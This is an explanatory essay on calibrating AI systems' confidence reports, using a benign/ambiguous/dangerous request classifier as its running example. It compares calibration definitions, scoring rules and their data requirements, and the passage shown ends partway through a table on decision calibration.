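# Calibrating only the chosen answer: is it enough for confidence reports in AI safety evaluations?

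## Calibration, reliability diagrams and the Brier score

An AI system that answers a question can also report how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, over many cases. Meteorologists worked out the basic methods for weather forecasts between about 1950 and the early 1970s, and researchers now apply them to language models. Evaluations of language models usually check only the probability of the answer the system gave and ignore the probabilities of the answers it didn't choose. This is enough for many purposes. The question is when it becomes unsafe because one of the other answers is the dangerous one.

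Suppose a system sorts requests to a chatbot into three categories: benign, ambiguous and dangerous. For one request it reports "benign, 90%". "Benign" is its top answer, the one it reports and normally the one it gives the highest probability. The 90% is its confidence, the probability it gives that the top answer is correct. The alternatives, "ambiguous" and "dangerous", share the other 10%. The report doesn't show how that 10% is divided, which can affect whether an operator lets the request through. If "ambiguous" gets 9% and "dangerous" gets 1%, the operator may reasonably do so. If "dangerous" gets 9% and the probabilities are accurate, about one such request in eleven is dangerous, and the operator will probably want a person to look at it first.

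### Calibration

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0 and 1 instead of a flat yes or no. One outcome can hardly refute it, since events with a probability of 0.9 fail to happen one time in ten. A long run of forecasts is another matter. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the requirement this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, for every value q between 0 and 1,

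P(the top answer is correct, given confidence q) = q

This is confidence calibration. It groups answers only by their stated confidence, so in the example "benign, 90%" and "dangerous, 90%" are counted together. Stricter definitions assess each answer separately or include the probabilities given to the answers that weren't chosen. All of these definitions apply to a set of forecasts, so meeting one doesn't show that any single forecast is reliable.

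### Reliability diagrams

The standard picture of calibration is the reliability diagram, which plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. If a forecaster uses only a few values, say 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, the analyst groups the cases by value and plots one point per group. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. For a system's confidence in its own answers, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence.

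Computed probabilities rarely repeat exactly, so analysts sort them into bins. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width and plot the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. But when Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, they got three drastically different diagrams. They instead let the data determine the bins. They assume that the true frequency of rain never falls as the stated probability rises, and their algorithm merges neighboring forecast values wherever the observed frequencies break that order.

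Wide bins can also hide errors that cancel. For example, a model might give 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 30 are right. It is overconfident in the first group, where its accuracy is 0.8, and underconfident in the second, where its accuracy is 0.75. If all 100 answers go into one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.78, so the bin's point lies exactly on the diagonal.

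As Guo and colleagues point out, a reliability diagram alone also does not show how many cases each bin holds. A point far from the diagonal may represent half the data or four unlucky forecasts. Meteorologists therefore often print a histogram of the forecasts alongside the diagram, and many add consistency bars, which Bröcker and Smith (2006) introduced in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*. The method assumes that the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, repeatedly simulates outcomes from the stated probabilities, and records how much the observed frequency in each bin varies by chance. Each bar marks the range that covers, say, 95% of the simulated frequencies. *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (2020) attaches these bars to the diagonal and treats a point outside them as grounds for rejecting the assumption of calibration.

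The rest of the arithmetic uses one example, in which a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, and 48 of them are right. It gives 40 answers with confidence 0.6, and 24 of them are right. The second group lies on the diagonal, but the first has an accuracy of 0.8 where calibration requires 0.9. Because the answers in each group share one stated probability, the bar follows directly from the binomial distribution. A calibrated model would get between 49 and 58 of the 60 right in about 95% of repetitions. The observed 48 is just outside that range, and a calibrated model would do that badly or worse only about 1.5% of the time. If the group had 15 answers and 12 were right, the gap would be the same size but would be only weak evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated model would do as badly or worse about 18% of the time.

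### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin, take the distance between average confidence and accuracy, and then average these distances, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In the 100-question example, the group at 0.9 holds 60% of the answers and has a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy. The group at 0.6 has no gap, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin rather than the average. Here it is 0.1.

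ECE has the same problem with bins. In the example where the errors cancel, it is 0.12 with two bins and zero with one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adds that estimates of ECE are statistically biased and that papers rarely justify their choice of bins. The bigger gap in current practice may be that developers publish no measure of calibration at all. The paper reviews the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They cover dozens of benchmarks, but none gives a measure of calibration. The GPT-4 report did, but later ones dropped the practice.

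### The Brier score, with two outcomes and with many

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had a different worry, about forecasters who play the scoring system. If a scheme pays best for something other than an honest opinion, forecasters will study the scheme instead of the weather. The score that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed as a cure takes the probability for every possible outcome, subtracts 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for each of the others, squares the differences and adds them up:

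many-outcome Brier score = (1/n) Σ over cases Σ over outcomes (stated probability − 1 or 0)²

Zero is perfect. The worst possible score is 2, for a forecaster who put all the probability on something that did not happen.

Most authors today use a shorter version for yes-or-no events. With p for the stated probability and y for the result, 1 if the event happened and 0 if not,

two-outcome Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

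This version of the score runs from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no event it is half of Brier's original score, because Brier counted the error on "rain" and the equal error on "no rain" separately. Anyone comparing published scores has to find out which convention was used for each.

With three categories, the choice of formula changes what the score measures. Suppose version A of the sorting system gives a request 90% benign, 9% ambiguous and 1% dangerous, while version B gives it 90% benign, 1% ambiguous and 9% dangerous. If the request turns out to be dangerous, the two-outcome score, applied to whether "benign" was correct, is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for both. The many-outcome score is 0.81 + 0.0081 + 0.9801, about 1.80, for version A and 0.81 + 0.0001 + 0.8281, about 1.64, for version B. Version B's score is lower, and so better, because it gave "dangerous" a higher probability. If requests like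 this one are dangerous 9% of the time and ambiguous 1% of the time, version B also has the better many-outcome score on average, 0.182 against 0.195, while the average two-outcome score is 0.09 for both.

Evaluations of language models nearly always use the two-outcome formula to score the event "my answer was right". In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a model picks one of four options and attaches one probability to the pick. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) computes both the Brier score and ECE from a stated confidence and a mark of right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count this as an advantage, and it does make adoption easier, because most benchmarks already record correctness and a developer needs only a confidence figure to report calibration. But the calculation leaves out the probabilities of the alternatives.

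### Proper scoring rules

A score is a proper scoring rule if forecasters get their best expected result by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory, but for the two-outcome Brier score a few lines of algebra are enough. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states q. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

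p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term is smallest only when q equals p, so only an honest report achieves the best expected score.

Some plausible scores lack this property. A teaching note, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), contrasts squared error with absolute error, the distance between the stated probability and the result. A forecaster who believes 0.72 and says 0.72 expects an absolute error of about 0.40, but saying 1 lowers this to 0.28. Under this rule, anyone who thinks "yes" is more likely than "no" gets the lowest expected error by claiming certainty.

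Accuracy, which gives one point if the most probable answer is correct and nothing otherwise, is proper but not strictly so, as Gneiting and Raftery show. Misreporting probabilities can't improve a forecaster's expected accuracy, but it doesn't always reduce it either. A model can move its confidence from 0.51 to 0.99 without changing its accuracy, so a leaderboard ranked by accuracy contains no information about confidence. The many-outcome Brier score is strictly proper for the entire list of probabilities. In the sorting example, reporting version A when version B is true worsens the average score by the squared distance between the two lists, 0.08² + 0.08² = 0.0128, which is the gap between 0.195 and 0.182. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

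### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The Brier score reflects both how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies and how well they distinguish cases with different outcomes. An evaluator would like to see these separately, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them.

Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability f. In a given group, let o be the share of cases in which the event happened, and let ō be the share over all cases. Within the group, the average of (f − y)² equals

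(f − o)² + o(1 − o)

by the same algebra that shows the score to be proper. Now average over all groups, weighting each by its share of the cases. The (f − o)² part becomes the reliability term. For the remainder, the weighted average of o is ō, and the weighted average of o² is ō² plus the spread of the group frequencies around ō. So the average of o(1 − o) is ō(1 − ō) minus that spread, and

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

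where

- reliability is the weighted average of (f − o)²,
- resolution is the weighted average of (o − ō)²,
- uncertainty is ō(1 − ō).

Reliability measures the squared distance of the points from the diagonal, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in how often the event happened, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, and it is highest when the event happens half the time.

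For the 100 answers, the overall accuracy is 72 out of 100, so ō = 0.72.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Part of reliability | Part of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006 | 0.6 × 0.08² = 0.00384 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0² = 0 | 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.00576 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 0.72 | 0.006 | 0.0096 |

Uncertainty is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, so the Brier score is 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198. Adding up the individual penalties gives the same score, since 48 penalties of 0.01, 12 of 0.81, 24 of 0.16 and 16 of 0.36 total 19.8, or 0.198 per answer.

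Almost all of this score comes from the uncertainty term, which is common and makes raw Brier scores hard to interpret. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that Murphy's version of the identity is exact when forecasts take a limited set of values, but not when they are continuous.

Zhu and Ebert, in a note on verifying weather forecasts, observe that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. If the model's users learn to read its 0.9 as 0.8, the reliability term drops to zero and the Brier score drops to 0.192. The resolution stays at 0.0096 because relabeling a group does not change which cases are in it.

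One set of real forecasts can be better calibrated than another but less informative, with a worse Brier score. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, analyzed two experienced forecasters' predictions of aircraft icing near large US cities. Their outlooks for 12 to 18 hours ahead were close to the diagonal. Their forecasts for the next 1 to 8 hours were visibly off it, with icing occurring about 25% of the time when they said 50%. The short-range forecasts nevertheless had the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21. Part of the difference came from slightly easier cases, but the short-range forecasts also had higher resolution, 0.07 against 0.05, and they still did better when Brown measured each set against a constant forecast of the average frequency.

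### The constant forecaster

Suppose another model answers the same 100 questions, gets the same 72 right, and reports a confidence of 0.72 for every answer. Its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal, and its ECE and reliability term are both zero, so by the definition it is perfectly calibrated. Its resolution is also zero, and its confidence reports can't help anyone decide which answers to double-check.

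| | Original model | Always 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.06 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.006 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0096 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.198 | 0.2016 |

The constant model ranks first on ECE and second on the Brier score, where it loses by only 0.0036. The problem is starker in the sorting example. If 90% of requests are benign, a system that ignores the text and always answers "benign, 90%" is perfectly calibrated but never detects a dangerous request. Always reporting the overall frequencies of all three categories would be just as well calibrated and no more useful for identifying dangerous requests.

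Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are, because one must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. In Brier's illustration, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the scale from 0 to 2, which is better than the 0.42 that stating 30% every time would have scored. Gneiting and Raftery describe forecasts from long-run averages as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, the concentration of probability on few outcomes. In the rain forecasts for Niamey, two methods had almost the same miscalibration, 0.018 and 0.017 on a scale close to Murphy's reliability term, but the measure that corresponds to resolution was 0.030 for one and 0.056 for the other.

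Language model researchers now often report a measure of discrimination alongside ECE, as *CALIBER* (2026) does. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, AUROC is 0.62 for the original model and 0.5, or chance level, for the constant one. But AUROC does not measure calibration, since raising every confidence by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

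Language models can come close to the constant forecaster. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three small open-weight models to state their confidence on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies gave a figure below 0.5, and the models gave high confidence to wrong answers much as they did to right ones. Training one of the models with a reward for calibration lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The few confidence values it usually gave had moved toward its average accuracy, but it had not become better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

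### Scoring a system on its own answers

The Brier score penalizes the constant forecaster, but its two-outcome form has a weakness when the event is "my answer was right". A language model's own accuracy then sets the uncertainty term, which shrinks as accuracy approaches either 0 or 1. In rain forecasting, by contrast, the uncertainty term is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days, because forecasters don't influence how often it rains.

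The baseline in *ConfidenceBench* guesses at random among four options, honestly reports 25% confidence, and has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The model in the worked example, with 72 answers out of 100 right, has a worse score of 0.198. A system could even score a perfect 0 by deliberately choosing an answer it knows to be false and reporting zero confidence in it. The rule is still strictly proper, in that a system does best by reporting its honest confidence in the answer it gave, but it doesn't determine which answer the system should give. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask every field to print a calibration score beside its main performance measure, and that pairing is essential for this score.

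The many-outcome score ranks the two systems correctly. The guesser, with 25% on each option, scores 0.75. If the model in the worked example faced four options and spread its remaining probability evenly over the other three, it would score about 0.45. An evaluator needs a probability for every option to compute this score, so when there are three options, a system that reports only "benign, 90%" has supplied just one of the three probabilities needed.

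## Theory: what each definition of calibration checks

Every definition of calibration sorts cases into groups and compares a stated probability with a frequency in each group. Definitions stricter than confidence calibration use finer groups or compare more of the stated probabilities, and testing them requires more data.

In the formulas below, Y is the true answer, T is the top answer and C is the confidence. If the system gives every option a probability, R is the list of those probabilities and R_a is the probability for answer a. Each formula must hold for every value of q that the system uses.

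### Five definitions

Confidence calibration, which pools all answers with the same confidence, is in this notation

P(Y = T, given C = q) = q

Top-label calibration requires, for every answer a,

P(Y = a, given T = a and C = q) = q

Among all cases where the system reports the same answer with confidence q, a share q must be correct. For example, "benign, 90%" and "dangerous, 90%" must each be right 90% of the time.

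Class-wise calibration requires, for every answer a,

P(Y = a, given R_a = q) = q

Among all cases where the model gives "dangerous" probability q, a share q must be dangerous, whether or not "dangerous" was the top answer. The same must hold for every other answer.

Top-K calibration covers the K most probable answers. Write T_k for the answer in rank k and C_k for its probability. Then for each rank from 1 to K,

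P(Y = T_k, given C_k = q) = q

This version, top-K-confidence calibration, pools different answers that hold the same rank. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) adds a stricter version, top-K-label calibration, which also groups cases by which answer holds the rank.

Full calibration requires, for every answer a and every list r that the system reports,

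P(Y = a, given R = r) = r_a

Among all requests that get exactly 90% benign, 9% ambiguous and 1% dangerous, the true categories occur in those proportions.

Full calibration implies all the others. If the shares are right for each list, they stay right when an analyst pools the lists that have the same top answer and confidence, or the same entry for "dangerous". Top-label calibration implies confidence calibration for the same reason. But neither confidence calibration nor class-wise calibration implies the other, and examples of both failures follow.

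### One name for two definitions

Many papers say "top-label calibration" when they mean confidence calibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) used the phrase that way before Gupta and Ramdas gave it a stricter meaning, and both meanings are still in use. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists "top-label" as another name for confidence calibration. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, cites Gupta and Ramdas for the claim that decisions based on a confidence threshold need top-label calibration. But the paper's formal definition conditions only on the confidence, so it describes confidence calibration. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting miscalibrated models, avoids the ambiguity by using the term "top-class calibration".

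The formula in a paper is a better guide than the name to which kind of calibration is being tested. It is confidence calibration if only the confidence appears after "given" in the formula, and top-label calibration if the identity of the answer appears there too.

Full calibration is also called canonical, joint, strong, distribution or multiclass calibration. Some papers just say "calibrated", which leaves the type of calibration unclear. In *Classifier Calibration*, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) complain that authors who build on work about confidence calibration don't always notice how much weaker it is than full calibration.

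### Two patients with the same confidence

Gupta and Ramdas show what confidence calibration can hide with an example of two equally common kinds of patient. The system tells the first kind that they have disease 1, with confidence 0.6, and it is right 20% of the time. It tells the second kind that they have disease 2, also with confidence 0.6, and it is always right. Across all the answers with confidence 0.6, the accuracy is

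0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6

so the system is perfectly confidence calibrated and its expected calibration error is 0. An analyst who separates the two diseases finds a gap of 0.4 in each group, since 0.6 is far too high for the first disease and far too low for the second. The top-label version of the error averages these gaps:

0.5 × |0.2 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.6| = 0.4

If the two answers were "benign" and "dangerous" instead, 80% of the requests the system called benign would not be benign, but a reliability diagram of its confidence would still show a single point exactly on the diagonal.

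The confidence error is never larger than the top-label error, because pooling answers lets an overestimate for one offset an underestimate for another. Gupta and Ramdas also found a milder form of the pattern in a real image classifier.

Gupta and Ramdas base their argument for the stricter definition on what the recipient of a report knows. A system always reports its confidence with an answer. A patient who hears "disease D, 60%" wants to know what share of the people told the same thing have disease D. Confidence calibration instead concerns the share of correct answers among everyone who was told "60%" about any disease. They conclude that the evaluator should condition on everything reported, and they see no justification for leaving out the answer.

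The principle of conditioning on everything a system reports is convincing, and it supports more than top-label calibration. It gives exactly top-label calibration when a system reports only an answer and a confidence, but full calibration when the system reports a probability for every option. Gupta and Ramdas don't go that far because full calibration takes too much data to verify.

### Two options

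With two options, top-label calibration settles the probability of the other option as well. Suppose the only categories are benign and dangerous, and the system reports "benign" with confidence q. Top-label calibration means that a share q of these requests is benign. The rest must be dangerous, so

P(dangerous, given "benign" with confidence q) = 1 − q

which is the probability that the system gave to "dangerous". The answer and the confidence together determine the whole list, so top-label calibration and full calibration are the same condition here. Class-wise calibration is the same condition too, because either entry determines the other.

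Even with two options, confidence calibration is weaker than class-wise or full calibration. Suppose a system says "benign, 80%" and "dangerous, 80%" equally often, and is right 70% of the time when it says "benign" and 90% when it says "dangerous". Its pooled accuracy is 80%, so it passes. But 30% of the requests it calls benign are dangerous, while its reports imply 20%. Silva Filho and colleagues state that confidence, class-wise and full calibration are equivalent for two options, as do Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*. Both papers define confidence as the probability the system gives its top answer, and under that definition confidence calibration is not equivalent to the other two. It would be equivalent only if confidence meant the probability of one fixed answer, such as "dangerous".

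### Three options

With three options, top-label calibration constrains only the total probability of the two alternatives, not how it is split between them. Suppose the sorting system reports (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for benign, ambiguous and dangerous, and the true shares among requests given these probabilities are (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). "Benign" is right 90% of the time, as reported, so the system can be perfectly top-label calibrated. Yet 80 of every 1,000 such requests are dangerous, four times the 20 implied by the reported probabilities.

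The error could be larger, because at a confidence of 0.90, top-label calibration allows any true share of dangerous requests from 0 to 0.10, whatever probability the system gave to "dangerous".

Vaicenavicius and colleagues use a similar case to argue for looking past the top answer. Two classifiers look at the same image. One gives 0.9 to "no creature" and 0.1 to "person", while the other gives 0.9 to "no creature" and 0.1 to "animal". The usual evaluations treat the two outputs as identical, although a self-driving car might need to respond to them differently. Another of their examples is worse. A system makes two reports equally often:

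| Answer | First report | True share | Second report | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The confidence is 0.6 in both reports, and the accuracy is 0.7 for one and 0.5 for the other. The accuracies average 0.6, so the system is confidence calibrated. But none of the three answers is calibrated on its own. For example, the second report gives the third answer a probability of 0, but that answer is true 20% of the time.

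Both class-wise and top-K calibration detect the fourfold error in the sorting example. For class-wise calibration, an analyst collects the cases in which "dangerous" got 0.02 and finds that 8% of them are dangerous. For top-K calibration with K = 2, the analyst finds that the second-ranked answer, "ambiguous", got 0.08 but was true only 2% of the time. Top-K calibration is less dependable when the list of options is long, because it does not check the individual answers below rank K, which may well include a dangerous answer with a small probability.

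### Class-wise calibration has gaps of its own

Class-wise calibration uses every probability in the list, but it doesn't guarantee that the confidence in the top answer is right. Silva Filho and colleagues construct an example with 40 cases in four groups of ten:

| Report | How often each answer was true |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
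| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

Each answer passes. The first answer, for instance, got a probability of 0.4 in the second and third rows, and it was true in 3 + 5 = 8 of those 20 cases. But the top answer got 0.4 in the first and second rows, and it was right in only 4 + 3 = 7 of those 20 cases, an accuracy of 0.35. The first answer is calibrated at 0.4 partly because of the third row, where it was not the top answer. Silva Filho and colleagues call such cases rare.

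An evaluator could require both class-wise and top-label calibration. This is a much stronger test, but it doesn't guarantee full calibration. Suppose a system chooses among answers A, B and C, and reports the six orderings of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) equally often. When it reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the true share of A is 0.05 higher than reported, the true share of B is 0.05 lower, and the true share of C matches the report. For the other three orderings, the errors in A and B have the opposite signs.

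| Report for (A, B, C) | True shares |
|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) |
| (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.35, 0.05, 0.60) |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.15, 0.55, 0.30) |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.25, 0.65, 0.10) |
| (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | (0.55, 0.15, 0.30) |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.05, 0.35, 0.60) |

All six lists are wrong, but the system still meets three definitions of calibration because its errors cancel on average. When A is the top answer, its confidence is 0.6 and its true share is 0.65 in one row and 0.55 in the other, which averages to 0.6. The same happens for B, and C's confidence equals its true share, so the system is top-label calibrated. It is also class-wise calibrated. A gets 0.3 in two rows, with true shares of 0.35 and 0.25, and 0.1 in two rows, with true shares of 0.15 and 0.05. B's errors cancel in the same way. The system is also top-K-label calibrated for all three ranks,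 because here an answer's probability determines its rank.

If A is the dangerous answer, these errors matter to anyone who reads the whole report. The system gives A a probability of 0.1 in two of its reports, but A is true 15% of the time when the top answer is B and 5% of the time when it is C. The reader can see which answer is on top, but the stated probability of A doesn't reflect that difference. Vaicenavicius and colleagues published a version of this example with shifts of 0.1 instead of 0.05. In their version, when either of the first two answers has a stated probability of 0.1, it is true 20% of the time or never, depending on the report.

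With four or more options, class-wise calibration can also fail when a user adds probabilities together. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, describe a user who wants to know whether an image shows a cat or a dog and adds the two probabilities. The sum may be far from calibrated even if each probability is calibrated by itself. Four equally frequent reports are enough to show it:

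| Report for (cat, dog, car, bus) | True shares | Stated "cat or dog" | True "cat or dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

All four answers are class-wise calibrated, but the sum for the animals is wrong in every row. An animal is twice as likely when the stated sum is 0.4 as when it is 0.5. A safety classifier with separate categories for weapons and fraud would have the same problem if its operator added them up to get the probability of harm. This can't happen with three options, because the sum of any two probabilities is 1 minus the third. An evaluator who knows in advance which categories the operator will combine can test their combined probability, which is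 one of the partial checks that Vaicenavicius and colleagues propose.

### Why full calibration needs so much data

To check full calibration directly, an evaluator has to collect many cases with the same, or nearly the same, list of probabilities. Suppose the system rounds every probability to a multiple of 0.1. Confidence calibration then involves at most 11 groups, however many options there are. Class-wise calibration involves at most 11 groups per option, or at most 110 for ten options. Full calibration involves one group for each possible list, which means 11 groups for two options, 66 for three, 1,001 for five, 92,378 for ten, and about 20 million for twenty.

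Binning is only one way to test calibration, but Gopalan and colleagues proved that no method avoids the problem in general. They consider any test that usually accepts perfectly calibrated systems and usually rejects systems whose distance from calibration is at least α. With m options, and m large enough, such a test needs at least

(c/α)^((m − 1)/2)

cases, where c is a fixed constant. For a small enough α, every two additional options multiply the requirement by the same factor, c/α.

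The proof compares two imaginary systems that choose their reports at random from the same very large set of lists. In the first, which is perfectly calibrated, the true answer is drawn afresh with the stated probabilities each time a list is reported. In the second, one answer is drawn for each list in advance and reused every time that list appears. The second system is badly miscalibrated, because each of its lists spreads probability over several answers when only one ever occurs. An evaluator can tell the two systems apart only if some lists repeat, because a single draw looks the same either way.

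If a system used every possible list equally often, the number of cases needed before one repeats would grow with the square root of the number of lists, as in the birthday problem. With the 92,378 lists for ten options, the evaluator would need about 360 cases for an even chance of seeing any list twice, and millions to measure the frequencies within each list.

This is the main argument for weaker definitions, and it is a good one when there are many options. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) says that so much research uses coarser groups because the number of bins grows, but that these groups often come without guarantees for the decisions people want to make. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) notes that full calibration may be stricter than practice requires.

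However, the lower bound is for the worst case, in which a system spreads its reports thinly over an enormous number of lists. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error* (Bairaktari and Nguyen, 2025) shows that the difficulty depends on how the evaluator adds up the errors. Under the usual sum, many tiny errors in rare groups can produce a large total. If the measure gives more weight to large groups, the number of cases needed to recalibrate a system no longer grows exponentially with the number of options. At the extreme, the measure is the largest error in any one group, weighted by the group's share of all cases. With a tolerance of 0.01, any group that holds less than 1% of the cases passes automatically. This requires much less data, but it is a problem for safety work because a kind of report that appears once in 200 requests could be completely wrong about danger and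 still pass.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a definition that is stricter than class-wise calibration but weaker than full calibration. It requires the summed probability of every subset of options to be close to calibrated, which covers the cat-or-dog problem. For any fixed tolerance, the data and computing time needed to test it grow only polynomially with the number of options, although the exponent rises as the tolerance shrinks.

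Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, keep full calibration as the target and estimate the error without bins. They train a second model to correct the first model's lists of probabilities, then measure how much the corrections help on cases the second model has not seen. If the corrections help, that is evidence that the original lists were miscalibrated. On average the estimate can't exceed the true error, but it can fall below it when the second model misses a pattern, so a low estimate doesn't establish that the system is calibrated.

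When a safety classifier has only three categories, the amount of data required is a much weaker reason not to check full calibration. Gupta and Ramdas describe full calibration as infeasible with even four or five options, though their appendix offers binning schemes that they expect to work reasonably up to about five. With three options and probabilities in tenths, there are 66 possible lists of probabilities, so 100 cases for each would take 6,600 labeled requests. A group of 100 is also large enough to expose the fourfold error. If the report (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) were calibrated, about 2 requests in the group would be dangerous. The true shares would produce about 8, and a calibrated system would reach 8 or more in only about 1 in 1,000 such groups.

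## Theory: which decisions a calibrated top answer can support

Full calibration supports every possible decision, but an operator with two or three available actions rarely needs it. Whether a calibrated top answer is enough depends on what the operator can do and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Choosing the action with the least expected loss

Decision theory describes a choice by its possible actions and the loss for each combination of action and true answer. Suppose the operator of the sorting system can answer a request right away or first take a precaution, such as paying a person to read it. The precaution always works and has a fixed cost.

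| Action | If benign | If ambiguous | If dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the request | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Take the precaution | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The units are arbitrary, since only the ratios affect the choice. Write R_a for the stated probability of answer a, as before, and L(a, d) for the loss from action d when a is true. The expected loss of action d is

Σ over answers a of R_a × L(a, d)

and the standard rule is to choose the action for which this sum is smallest. If the system reports (0.97, 0.029, 0.001) for benign, ambiguous and dangerous, answering has an expected loss of 0.029 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.029. That is less than 5, so the operator should answer. If the report is (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the expected loss is 10.02 and the operator should take the precaution. The top answer and the confidence are the same in both reports.

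The rule treats stated probabilities as true frequencies, so it works well only if they are calibrated in the ways that affect the choice.

### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a definition in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. They imagine a developer who supplies the same predictions to many users, such as hospitals that offer different treatments. The developer doesn't know the users' losses, but can promise that the predictions will serve everyone whose losses belong to a given family.

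Each loss function in the family has its own least-expected-loss rule. Write D(R) for the action that a rule D selects when the system reports the list R. The predictions are decision calibrated for the family if, for every loss L in it and every rule D that is best for some loss in it, with the same set of actions,

average of Σ R_a × L(a, D(R)) = average of L(Y, D(R))

Both averages are over all cases. The left side is the loss a user can calculate from the predictions alone, and the right side is the loss the user actually suffers.

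This gives each user two guarantees. The first is accurate loss estimation, which is the equation applied to the user's own rule. A hospital can calculate its average loss in advance, which is useful because it may never learn some patients' true diagnoses. The second is no regret, meaning that no other rule from the family would have given the user a lower average loss. To see why, compare the user's rule with any other rule from the family. The user's rule picks the action with the smallest expected loss in every case, so its calculated loss is no higher than the other rule's. Each rule's calculated loss equals its actual loss, so the same is true of their actual losses.

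### Which decisions each definition supports

Theorem 1 of the paper matches three of the calibration definitions to families of decisions. In each row, predictions meet the definition on the left if and only if they are decision calibrated for the family on the right.

| Definition | Family of decisions |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Give an answer or abstain. A correct answer costs 0, any wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs a fixed amount β between 0 and 1. |
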